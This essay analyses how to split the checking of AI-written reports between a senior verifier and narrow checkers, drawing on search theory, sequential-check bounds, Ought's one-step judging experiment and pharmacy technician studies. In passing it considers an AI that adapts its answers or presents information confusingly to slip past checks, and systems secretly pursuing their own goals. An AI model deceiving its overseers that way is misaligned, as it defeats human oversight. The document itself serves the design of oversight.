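So far every page has had the same number of minutes, which is rarely the best division. Much of search theory deals with putting more effort where the object is more likely to be. Suppose the first half of the report contains 80% of the local errors. Dividing 600 minutes equally between the halves finds 95.0% of all local errors. According to the formula, the best division is about 369 minutes for the first half and 231 for the second, which finds 96.0%. The gain is larger when time is short. With 120 minutes, an equal division finds 45%, while spending all the time on the first half finds 56%.

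But the searcher needs to be right about where the errors are. If most of them are in the second half instead, the split of 369 and 231 minutes finds only 91.5% of the errors. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) draws this distinction for searches with limited effort, where the searcher has only a belief about the target's position. Under an optimal search plan, the true chance of finding a stationary target approaches one as search effort grows, but this doesn't guarantee finding it within ten hours.

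Either arrangement allows more time for risky chapters. An organisation can assign two checkers to such a chapter, and a senior verifier can spend longer on it. But the organisation usually has to decide this before anyone has read the report, while the senior can decide during the check, for example after finding three errors in chapter 4.

### Blind spots favour more than one reader

A reader with a blind spot for one kind of error finds those errors at a rate of zero. Suppose that everybody otherwise works at the senior's rate, but each person has a 10% chance of being blind to any given error, independently of the others. After six minutes of reading in, the senior finds 0.9 × 94.9%, or 85.4%, of the errors. Twenty people who each search the whole report for their remaining 24 minutes find 88.3%, even though reading in takes 120 minutes of their combined time. The group finds more than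 the senior only if the chance of a blind spot is roughly 6% or higher.

Twenty readers are far too many for this purpose, however. Under the same assumptions, two people with 300 minutes each find 90.6%, and four or five people find 91.6%. Beyond that, the time lost to extra reading-in outweighs the benefit of more readers. If blind spots are the main worry, the organisation might do better with two seniors for five hours each than with one senior or many low-skill checkers.

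Partition gives no such protection. With the same blind spots and reading-in time, 20 checkers who each read a separate part find 81.8% of the errors, less than the senior finds. Their result varies less from one report to the next than the senior's, because one checker's blind spot affects only a twentieth of the report. But an organisation should not expect splitting the report by pages to increase the number of errors found.

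These figures depend on blind spots being independent between people. If all 20 checkers took the same course and the course left something out, the group's advantage would disappear.

### Errors that nobody is in a position to see

When the task is partitioned by pages, no checker can find an error that spans parts. If there are no blind spots and reading in takes six minutes, the checkers find 90.9% of the nine local errors and none of the three cross-part ones, or about 8.2 of the 12. The senior finds 94.9% of all 12, or about 11.4. Giving the checkers more time on their own parts hardly helps. Even with 2,400 minutes, which is what the same spending on wages would buy, they find just under nine.

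The senior's 11.4 is generous, because it assumes a cross-part error is no harder to notice than a local one. Replication gives every reader the whole report, but this helps little with cross-part errors when each reader has time for only a few pages. Suppose one careful reading of the report takes 300 minutes, so a person with 24 minutes can carefully read 8% of it. If they choose their pages at random, the chance that they read both halves of a cross-part error is about 0.08², or 0.64%. Among 20 such readers, there is an 81% chance that at least one has read any given page, but only a 12% chance that at least one has read both halves of the error.

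Somebody with twice as much time reads twice as many pages but can compare four times as many pairs of pages. Each extra minute therefore adds more pairs than the one before, until they have read everything. This steepening curve favours a single reader, even if the senior is no cleverer than the checkers. Any patient person with ten hours who remembers what they read would have the same advantage over 20 people with half an hour each.

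This applies only to errors that span more than one part and that nobody has thought to ask about. A checker who already has a question, such as the one about serious incidents, can search the chapters for the term in a few minutes.

### How much time did splitting take in experiments?

The invented figures don't show how much is lost by splitting a task in practice. The most direct experiments compare a task done whole with the same task cut into microtasks, small steps that a person can complete separately. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues recruited 110 people online and had each of them do one of three jobs both whole and in pieces.

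The 42 people who did arithmetic added up a receipt with ten items, all at once or by adding one item at a time to a running total. Another 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, by dragging the lines into order or by comparing them two at a time. The remaining 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook, whole or in five short clips. Everyone did each version once undisturbed and once with eight interruptions, in random order. The recorded times left out the interruptions.

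The pieces took longer in total than the whole task, mainly because participants had to do extra work to link them. In the arithmetic task, they typed a new running total for each item instead of a single sum at the end. Cheng and colleagues put the extra time for uninterrupted arithmetic at about 42 seconds, but the coefficient in their regression is about 19 seconds. The regression also gives about 55 seconds for the whole task, so the overhead was roughly a third to three quarters of the original time, depending on which figure is used.

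Transcribing a clip in pieces did not take significantly longer than transcribing it whole. Participants who had the whole clip started and stopped it about five times, so they seem to have been dividing the task themselves. Similarly, if an experienced checker already works through a report as a series of separate questions, handing over the questions one by one may add little time.

People also made fewer errors in all three tasks when the work was split into pieces. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps reduced how much people had to remember, as a written running total does. When asked about difficulty, an average of 77% of participants preferred the pieces. Interruptions seemed to slow people down when they did the task whole but not when they did it in pieces, although this difference was only weakly significant.

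The experiment did not hold attention equal, so it does not show that narrow roles are better. In arithmetic and sorting, people spent longer on the pieces and made fewer mistakes, which is roughly what the budget view predicts. Transcription is better evidence that division itself can help, since accuracy improved there without a significant increase in time. But one person did all the pieces, so nobody had to take over a half-finished receipt from someone else. The researchers had also divided the tasks beforehand, and the recorded times do not include that work. The results are therefore some evidence about working in small steps, which a senior could do alone, but almost no evidence about reading-in time for 20 people.

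The tasks also took a few minutes at most, and people were producing answers rather than checking somebody else's. Cheng and colleagues note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure for splitting. They also doubt that splitting would help if people had only three lines to sort instead of seven, because three lines fit in short-term memory.

Repetition could save the checkers some of the time they lose to reading in. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) gave online workers sequences of small writing tasks, and people completed the simple ones faster when the previous task was of the same type. A narrow checker who keeps answering the same question would get this benefit every time, while a senior who moves from a sum to a citation to a definition would get it less often. With six minutes of reading in, the checkers in the invented case need to be 24% faster than the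 senior to draw level, and repetition may provide part of that speedup on simple checks. But the senior can get the same benefit by checking all the sums in the report first and then all the citations.

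## Cutting the task into checks

A senior verifier who checks all the sums in a report and then all the citations is working from a list, even if they never write it down. An organisation can give such a list to narrow checkers if someone can write it, and if a report that passes every item is very likely to be sound. A senior verifier will usually have to write the list, because that requires knowing how such reports go wrong.

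### Writing the list

1. Write the claim so that it is either true or false. "The system is safe" is too vague. "In 10,000 test sessions, the system caused at most three serious incidents" will do.
2. List everything that must hold for the claim to be true.
3. Think of as many ways as possible in which the claim could be false, and confirm that each would make at least one item fail. Where one would not, add an item.
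4. Mark the items that nobody can answer without knowing the whole report, and give them to the senior.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this works perfectly. An AI system has drawn up a conference timetable and claims that it contains no conflicts. For ten sessions, the complete list has 100 requirements. Ten are that each session's time suits its speakers and its room. The other 90 cover the 45 pairs of sessions, with one check per pair for a clash of rooms and one for a clash of speakers. If the timetable has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joining a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the speaker check for that pair fails. Any conflict breaks at least one requirement by the definition of "conflict" used here, so step 3 takes no imagination. The organiser also writes the list before questioning the AI, so the AI's answers cannot influence what the organiser checks.

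A safety report offers no such definition of everything that could be wrong with it. Here is a partial list for the claim about 10,000 sessions:

| What must hold | What a person needs to see | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The incident table adds up to three or fewer | One table | Narrow checker |
| Every entry in the table matches the session log | The table and the log | Narrow checker |
| Every chapter uses the same definition of a serious incident | Each place where the term occurs | Narrow checker |
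| The developers gave a reason for every session they left out | The log and the methods chapter | Narrow checker |
| The test sessions resemble real use | The whole report, and knowledge of the users | Senior verifier |

The third item is there to catch a cross-part error. The last one can't be made much smaller.

Step 1 can also lose part of what readers need. Readers of the report want to know whether they can release the system, but the new claim covers only what happened in some tests. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method. Checking a formal version of a claim does not show that the formal version means the same as the original, and checking that a source supports a sentence does not show that the source is right. The senior should therefore also check the wording of the claim before anyone starts on the list.

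Step 3 is the hardest, but an organisation can test how well it went. It can collect 50 errors from earlier reports that the author of the list has not seen, and identify which item each error would have failed. If every error fails at least one item, the list probably covers at least 94% of such errors. If ten fail none, it covers about 80%, and careful checking of the items will not catch the rest. Checkers who catch 90% of the covered errors will then find 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all errors. A good senior verifier might find more without any list.

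This test overestimates the list's coverage, because the collection contains only errors that somebody once noticed. The list's author probably would not think of the errors that every earlier reader missed.

### How many passed checks are enough?

People make mistakes when they carry out checks, so even a complete list does not settle when to accept the claim. Zhang and colleagues work this out for one person who questions an AI system about its claim. They describe each check by three numbers:

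- q, the false-pass bound, is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. For a randomly chosen item from a complete list of J requirements, q is 1 − 1/J, because a false claim breaks at least one of them.
- c, the execution bound, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that the AI supplies what the person needs for the check when the claim is true.

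A false claim fails if the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This is a pessimistic figure, since it assumes that every mistake by the person lets the false claim through. If the person accepts only when all n checks pass, two products limit the errors:

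R = q̄₁ × q̄₂ × … × q̄ₙ, the highest chance of accepting a false claim

C = a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ, the lowest chance of accepting a true claim

Both products shrink with every added check. A target for false acceptance, δ, therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and a target for false rejection, γ, sets a maximum. In one example, q is 0.2, and the person carries out the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often. Using 2 to 11 checks then keeps false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%. With a weaker check or a less reliable person, there may be no number of checks that meets both targets.

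The checks do not have to be independent, as long as each bound holds whatever happened earlier in the review. The person can also stop early by keeping a running score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, and accepting the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. If δ is 5%, that threshold is 20. A false claim's score cannot grow on average, and a positive quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however the AI adapts its answers.

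To compare small checks with one big one, Zhang and colleagues need a formula for how reliably a person works. They assume

c = f(e) × exp(−ℓ/r),

where e is the effort spent on the check and ℓ is its mental load, meaning how much the person has to read and keep in mind. The function f rises with effort, and both f and r rise with expertise. If n checks share a total effort of E equally, each gets E/n, so any gain in reliability has to come from a lower load.

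Their Proposition 3 says how much lower. A review by n small checks meets both targets if the load of each is at most

r × ln(f(E/n) / τ), where τ is the larger of (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1 − q) and (1 − γ)^(1/n) / a.

Here τ is how reliably the person has to carry out each small check. One check of the whole claim, with false-pass bound q₀, misses the false-acceptance target if its load is above

r × ln((1 − q₀) × f(E) / (1 − δ)).

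Where both conditions hold, the small checks come with a guarantee that the single check lacks.

In the matrix example, a reviewer either redoes a multiplication or runs five random tests. Suppose an AI claims that A times B equals C, where all three are 20-by-20 matrices. For each test, the reviewer draws a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and the result by A, and compares this with C times t. If an entry of C is wrong, flipping the matching digit of t changes the comparison. At most one of the digit's two values can therefore hide the error, which is why q is 0.5.

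| | One full multiplication | Five random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per check | 120 | 24 |
| False-pass bound q | 0 | 0.5 |
| Assumed load per check | 0.20 | 0.010 to 0.014 |
| Highest load that meets the targets | 0.157 | 0.020 |
| Reliability needed per check | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| Reliability under the assumptions | 93.8% | 99.1% to 99.2% |
| False acceptance, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True acceptance, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |

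The targets are at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, and five is the only number of tests that meets both. Each passed test roughly halves the chance that a wrong product survives, from 50% after one test to 6.5% after four and 3.3% after five, so four tests are too few. With six tests, each gets only 20 units of effort, and the guaranteed rate of accepting correct products falls to about 87%, below the required 90%.

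The reviewer has to do each small test more reliably than the full multiplication, because a correct product must pass all five. The small tests' assumed load, which is at least 14 times lower, makes up for this. If its load were halved, the full multiplication would also meet both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%. More expertise has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues set expertise to 10 on a unitless scale, and by their formulas the full multiplication meets the targets once expertise reaches about 27. A senior verifier might therefore not need to split a task that a less experienced person has to split.

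The effort formula also favors the small checks. In it, reliability levels off at about 23 units of effort, so a person who spends 24 on a check is as reliable as one who spends 120. Under this assumption, about four-fifths of the effort spent checking the full multiplication adds no reliability. If reliability kept rising with effort, the single check would do better.

Checking a report is more like checking the timetable, where random checks do badly. If only one of the 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1% chance of testing it. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly therefore exposes the conflict with probability 0.009 per check, and needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions aren't guaranteed to expose the conflict.

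A checker who never made mistakes would need to go through all 100 requirements only once. A checker who is 90% reliable would miss a lone conflict up to 10% of the time, but a second independent pass reduces this to 1%, for 200 checks in total. Random checks can reveal whether work is careless throughout. If ten of the 100 requirements failed, 32 random checks would be enough to detect the problem. To find a single mistake in a long report, the organisation has to check the whole list.

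None of these results involves more than one checker or any human data, and Zhang and colleagues have not run the human experiment they propose. An average success rate would not be enough to apply the theorem, because c has to hold even when an AI presents accurate information in a confusing way.

They did run simulations with one language model questioning another, though the questioner did not use the prescribed checks or the running score. On 198 difficult science questions, a small model accepted 15% of wrong initial answers and 67% of right ones without asking for a change of answer. On 513 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same model accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Some of that set's answer keys are wrong, so the exact rates are doubtful. But the model's approval seems to have stopped being evidence that an answer was right once the questions were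 too hard for it. Narrow checkers could presumably have the same problem with checks beyond their training.

### Judges who saw one step

The closest thing to a human test is an experiment by Ought in which each judge saw only one step of an argument about a film review. A staff member read each review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. They supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second staff member added quotations meant to rebut each step. Each judge then estimated how likely their step was to hold. If the judges found any step too weak, the whole argument failed.

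The analysis covers 49 arguments (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones) and 2,722 judgements. These include judgements of the bare claims and of a simpler version with quotations but no smaller claims. The two-level version had 207 steps, and each received an average of 7.5 judgements.

For this version, Ought reports a precision of 0.91 (the share of accepted claims that were true) and a recall of 0.42 (the share of true claims that were accepted). The method accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. At that rate, an organisation would have to send more than half of its sound work to someone else for a second look.

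Even this depends on a choice that Ought made after seeing the data. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to decide whose estimate to count and how high it needed to be.

| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically the lowest estimate is above 23% (best fit) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Practically the lowest estimate is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
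| The estimate a quarter of the way up is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The middle estimate is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even for false claims, so the most sceptical judge provided most of the useful information. The precision of 0.91 is also based on only 11 accepted claims. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98, and that doesn't account for the fitting.

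Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the third setting in the table. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its supporting points were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both points sound right, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument showed otherwise. The person writing the rebuttal could not point this out because they could use only quotations from the review, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent.

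Other errors depended on context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". They were actually immature adults, but no short quotation could have corrected the impression, because the review made this clear through details scattered across the text, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college.

Ought suggests letting people write rebuttals in their own words and making the steps simpler, but had not tried either. For a list of checks, the obvious remedy is to ask directly about missing evidence. A judge who is asked "Which words show that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular?" can hardly miss the gap, whereas "Do these quotations support the claim?" directs attention to what is there. But the author of the list has to recognize the weak point to ask about it.

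Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer might describe a film's heroine at length and with sympathy without writing that the film is good, so the method had no quotation to use. In 8 of the 12 cases where the method rejected a true claim under the same setting, mistakes by the staff who built the argument contributed substantially. The staff were the researchers themselves, who knew the purpose of the experiment, so an ordinary organisation should expect to make at least as many mistakes when it splits up a task.

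The experiment does not compare the judges with a senior verifier at equal attention. Each two-level argument took about 32 judgements, while a whole review may be only 5,000 characters long, which anyone can read in a few minutes. Ought used short texts to test a method intended for much longer ones, so the high number of judgements relative to the length of the text is unsurprising. But the experiment does not show whether the method would do better on a text too long for one person to read.

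### Do difficult problems come apart at all?

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces, a method they call problem factorization. They hoped to get trustworthy answers from AI systems by having many copies work on small questions. Critics reply that this works badly with people, as anyone who has worked in a company knows. Ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a change in the software, and only someone who knows about both will see it. If a hundred people replaced the ten, with a tenth of the time each, nobody would understand the device well enough to notice such a solution.

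The critics accept that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But they argue that a method which relies on division throughout has to succeed on every part, and a single part that people cannot divide may ruin the result. They also expect trouble when people pass answers upwards, because people pass on striking answers more than dull ones, whether or not they are true. A large group can therefore end up with persuasive errors even if every member means well.

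A programming experiment in late 2018 supports them to some extent. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to somebody who had not seen it before. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalls in *solving math problems by relay* that reading the problem and the notes could take the whole ten minutes. They made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which somebody could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

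People who are more hopeful about factorization give several answers:

- Much of the waste in organisations comes from people with competing interests, and a group with a single goal would avoid it. The critics doubt that this is the main cause, because small start-ups in which nearly everyone wants the company to succeed have coordination problems too. What people mostly lack, they say, is information about each other's work.
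- Large companies achieve things that no individual could. This is true, but they also spend far more hours, so it says little about a comparison at equal attention.
- Copies of one AI model need to work out a good routine only once, and can then all use it. This helps people less, since an organisation has to train each of them. Narrow checkers do use the same routine on many reports, so they get part of the benefit.

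The objection seems to me to be weaker for checking than for solving problems, though it does not disappear.

The work being checked already exists, so checkers rarely need each other's answers before they can start. An item that nobody can divide is also less of a problem, because the organisation can give it to the senior verifier and the rest of the list to narrow checkers. The objection still holds where finding an error takes an engineer who can connect the laser with the software. In the invented case, if the author of the list foresees only one of the three cross-part errors, the checkers can find at most 10 of the 12 errors.

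### Items that remain a matter of judgement

Some checks stay difficult however finely the task is divided. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses assessments of whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One check might be how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to the new system. Experts may well disagree about this, whereas most proposals for splitting up oversight assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true for the research they have in mind.

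*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of which items these are, although its checkers were language models. The study looked for errors in 565 medical notes that three commercial AI products had written from doctors' consultations. A language model proposed possible errors, and 5,898 of them went to two other reviewers, one of which was the same model in a new role. Both had instructions to reject every possible error they could justify rejecting, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This process confirmed 618 errors, or about 10%.

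| Kind of error | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle the first three kinds by comparing the note with the transcript. For the last three, the reviewer must judge what the note should have contained or how firmly it should have stated something. The models confirmed these far less often.

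Many of those candidates may still have been real errors. Fox and colleagues had one of the models recheck a sample of 1,295 candidates, with instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instructions. For text under the wrong heading, it confirmed 88.5%, compared with 4.3% for the full strict panel. Two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. But they accepted nearly everything they saw, so this may partly reflect a willingness to agree.

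The instructions evidently determined most of the outcome, and they mattered most for errors that depend on a standard. If twenty people answer "is anything important missing from this note?", each will apply their own idea of what is important. An organisation can avoid some of this by writing the standard into the check: "Does the note list every medicine that the doctor prescribed? A mention anywhere in the note counts." The last sentence is needed because the panel sometimes rejected a missing fact on the ground that it appeared elsewhere in the note, as it did for ten of the rejections in a sample of 40. Somebody still has to decide whether a mention elsewhere is good enough, but a senior can decide this once for all the checkers.

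Nobody can write such a rule in advance for judging whether an experiment is relevant, so that item has to stay with the senior. The senior also has to check assumptions that several items share. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each give evidence that a system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, all ten would mislead about once in ten million cases. If the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten papers fail with it, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%. Ten checkers with one paper each could pass every paper correctly and never see the problem, unless the list has an eleventh item for checking the theory itself.

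## Training people for narrow checking roles

A good list of checks saves a senior verifier's time only if other people can carry it out. Hospital pharmacies have studied this since the 1970s. Their technicians, who have much less training than pharmacists, have taken over the final check of a medicine before it leaves the pharmacy, which was traditionally the pharmacist's job.

### Technicians in place of pharmacists

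In most of these studies, one technician packs single doses of each patient's medicines into a drawer, and a second person checks the contents against the order. *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors* (1994) compares pharmacists with specially trained technicians in the checking role at three hospitals in Washington State. Pharmacists did the checking from August to October 1991, and technicians did it from November to January. Investigators then re-checked a random sample of doses. Pharmacists had missed 107 errors in 49,718 doses (2.2 per thousand), and technicians had missed 50 in 55,470 (0.9 per thousand). About 27 of the pharmacists' misses and 16 of the technicians' were potentially serious.

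The share of errors each group caught also depends on how many it found, which the abstract gives as 0.0125% of doses for pharmacists. That would mean pharmacists caught only one error in 18. The figure is more likely a proportion (0.0125, or 1.25%), in which case pharmacists caught about 85% of the errors and technicians about 93%.

Few studies allow even this rough estimate. Wilson's *Review of Tech-Check-Tech* (2002) found ten studies of technician checking, but only two gave a detection rate. In those two, technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists caught 94%.

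Checkers are usually measured by accuracy, the share of doses that are right after the check. Nearly everyone scores high because most doses are right before it. At one teaching hospital, observers found errors in 3.6% of 140,755 doses that technicians had filled, so a checker who passed every dose without looking would have scored 96.4%. The pharmacists caught 79% of the errors, which left 0.75% of doses wrong. Their accuracy was over 99%, although they missed about a fifth of the errors.

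In *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication*, Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002) measured checking accuracy at two medical centres in Los Angeles County. The 29 pharmacists averaged 99.52% and the technicians 99.89%, so the pharmacists' error rate was about four times as high. The technicians had completed a course and had to exceed 99.8% in a series of audits before they could check on their own. The pharmacists took no such course, and their average was below the audit threshold. Of the 41 trainees, 39 qualified and the other two left for unrelated reasons, so the audits did not raise the technicians' average by excluding weak candidates. The training may have raised it, and the same course might have improved the pharmacists' accuracy just as much.

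A small trial in Vancouver found a similar gap. Klammer and Ensom (1994), in *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking*, compared two weeks of pharmacist checking with two weeks of technician checking. The pharmacists left 20 errors in 1,960 refills, and the technician left 6 in 2,376. Only one technician took part, and both the technician and the pharmacists knew about the assessment. In a second trial with intravenous medicines, the two groups left almost the same number of errors.

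All these studies had pharmacists and technicians check different doses, usually in different weeks. The dialysis programme described in *Technicians checking technicians* (1997) had both groups check the same 10,608 syringes. Technicians missed 17 errors, pharmacists missed 14, and both groups found another 69. If each group caught everything the other missed, there were 100 errors, of which technicians found 83 and pharmacists 86. The published totals do not quite add up, and nobody knows how many errors both groups missed, but the two groups' detection rates look about equal.

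| Comparison | Errors left by pharmacists, per 1,000 | Errors left by technicians, per 1,000 | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors* | 2.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Ambrose and colleagues | 4.8 | 1.1 | No |
| Klammer and Ensom, refills | 10.2 | 2.5 | No |
| Klammer and Ensom, intravenous | 0.8 | 1.2 | No |
| *Technicians checking technicians* | 1.3 | 1.6 | Yes |

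Technicians showed large advantages only in comparisons where they and pharmacists checked different doses, so changes in workload or in how carefully fillers worked could have contributed. A cautious reading is that trained technicians match pharmacists at this job. Community pharmacies provide a little more evidence for this. By 2016, four studies had tested technician checking there, and the two that reported accuracy found technicians at least as accurate as pharmacists. Three of the four also found that pharmacists gained time to advise patients.

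False rejection gets little attention in this literature. In the dialysis programme, technicians also rejected 70 syringes that were within the permitted limits, nearly as many as the errors they caught. A false alarm about a syringe takes a minute or so to resolve, but each one in a long technical report could take a senior verifier half an hour.

### What the technicians did not check

The Vancouver technicians checked the drug's name, form, dose, expiry date, quantity and warning labels against the order. They did not assess whether the drug suited the patient. When some staff objected that pharmacists sometimes noticed unsuitable medicines while checking refills, Klammer and Ensom answered that ward pharmacists reviewed each patient's medicines daily and should have enough time to catch gross errors.

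That is a good answer if the daily review catches everything pharmacists used to notice by accident. None of the studies seems to have measured this. They counted only errors on the list, so if a pharmacist noticed a dangerous combination of drugs, it wasn't counted. Phillip Grauss, a pharmacist quoted in *Technicians checking technicians*, raised the same worry about drug reactions and side effects that a technician might not recognise.

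If the detection rates estimated in Washington State applied to the invented safety report, checkers who catch 93% of its nine local errors would find 8.4 of them, and a senior who catches 85% would find 7.7. The difference is less than one error, so the senior would find more errors in total by noticing one of the three cross-part errors missing from the list.

Pharmacy is also unusually well suited to narrow checking roles. A technician can compare a tablet with an order in seconds, the order specifies the correct tablet, and checking one drawer requires no knowledge of the next. Checking that a percentage in an AI-written report matches its table is similar, but deciding whether a cited study supports a sentence is less so, because two careful people can disagree.

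Technicians can manage harder checks than counting tablets, though. Gundrum, Brown and Collingridge (2021), in *Chemotherapy order second check and error discovery rates by pharmacists and technicians*, studied second checks at one cancer clinic. After a pharmacist had checked each order, a second pharmacist and a specially trained technician each checked the dose calculations, fluids, infusion rates and other instructions. They agreed 96.8% of the time, and the technicians correctly identified more errors. The technicians already prepared chemotherapy as part of their job, so we shouldn't expect the same from a newcomer after a day's course.

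### The deaths in Calgary

Two patients in Calgary died in 2004 after receiving dialysis fluid that contained potassium chloride instead of sodium chloride. Technicians at a central pharmacy had taken the wrong product while making a batch. At that pharmacy, technicians checked other technicians' work. ISMP Canada (2004), a medication-safety organisation, put the appearance of the cartons first in its early list of contributing factors.

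In a June editorial, *Expanded Technician Roles versus Patient Safety*, Ensom and Tierney (2004) asked whether hospitals had pushed the technician's role too far and concluded that they had not. Their best argument is that technician checking often comes with controls that pharmacist checking lacks. Their own departments certified technicians before letting them check alone, kept testing them, and made them recertify if quality fell. They suspected that few departments did any of this for pharmacists. They also considered the harm of having pharmacists do the checking. Pharmacists were scarce, and comparing labels took time they could have spent finding harmful prescriptions on the wards.

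Both authors ran pharmacies that used the system, and Ensom had co-written the Vancouver trial, so they were not neutral. Their argument still seems right for routine doses, but it is weaker for rare disasters because the studies they relied on were too small to detect them. Even if 55,470 doses had contained no fatal error, the true rate could still be about one in 18,500.

When Klammer and Ensom surveyed large Canadian hospitals in the early 1990s, about a quarter of those that replied let technicians check bulk manufacturing or compounding, and only 3% let them check chemotherapy. They attributed this to hospitals extending the checking role furthest where an error seemed least harmful. But one wrong carton in a batch can reach many patients. An AI system that repeats a faulty calculation in fifty reports creates a similar risk, even if the calculation looks trivial in any one of them.

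Nobody knows whether a pharmacist would have noticed the wrong carton. Checking whether a product is sodium chloride is about as narrow as a check can be, so the deaths show that an easy check can fail, not that the job needed broader expertise. Where one failure could kill someone, a different kind of test, such as measuring the potassium in a finished bag, protects better than a second person looking at the same label.

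### Harder judgements in radiology and software

Reading a mammogram takes more judgement than matching a tablet to an order. In England, radiographers, who usually take the images, can train to read them alongside radiologists. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared about 400 readers from both professions across some 1.4 million screening examinations and found no significant difference in how many cancers the two groups detected.

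This is strong evidence that a medical degree is unnecessary for a difficult visual judgement. It is weaker evidence for hiring people with no background at all, because the radiographers worked with breast images every day and had postgraduate training in reading them. Their role was narrow in that they decided only whether a woman should come back for more tests, but they looked at the whole examination to do so.

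A software experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a narrow role, because its participants had similar skills. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili put 48 graduate students into teams of three to look for faults in written specifications. Some teams used a general checklist and some had no particular method. In the others, each member followed a procedure for one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

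The specialised teams found more faults. Their members were better at finding their own class of fault and no worse at finding the rest. This is surprising, since one would expect people with a narrow assignment to overlook other problems. The general checklist was no better than having no method.

In later attempts to repeat the result, Porter and Votta found the same advantage with professional developers, but separate groups in Italy and Sweden found no significant difference between the methods. A specialised procedure presumably helps only if people follow it and it is better than what they would do anyway.

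Each student also read the whole specification, so the experiment did not test giving people separate pages. It suggests a design between the two extremes, in which people check different questions but everyone reads the complete document. That works for a specification of a few dozen pages. For a 300-page report, the time each person spends reading would cancel most of the benefit.

### How to train a narrow checker

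Training starts with a written rule, which is harder to write than it looks. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 members of Google Health teams that collected doctors' judgements of medical images. On one project, half the doctors understood a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless. On another, doctors' ratings of glaucoma risk from the same eye photograph covered all four points of a four-point scale. These doctors were experts, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the problem.

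The teams learned to write the rule with a specialist, try it on a few trusted people, and revise it before training everyone else. They added pictures of borderline cases and worded questions carefully. To avoid missing disease, a clinical specialist preferred "Can [condition] be ruled out?" to asking how confident the doctor was that it might be present. For a report, checkers will answer "Does the source give this number for this year?" more consistently than "Is the citation good?"

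The doctors also needed to know roughly how common the disease was in the images. Otherwise, a doctor who had already found more cases than a normal clinic would produce might start calling doubtful images healthy. Someone checking an AI system's citations could likewise start accepting doubtful ones after finding ten false ones in an hour.

Trainees then practice and take a test. The Northland Association of Pharmacy Technicians' *Tech-Check-Tech Toolkit* (2021), written for pharmacies in North Dakota, specifies a one-hour course and at least eight hours of one-to-one practice. The trainee then completes at least five audits of 20 or more prescriptions each and must reach 99% accuracy.

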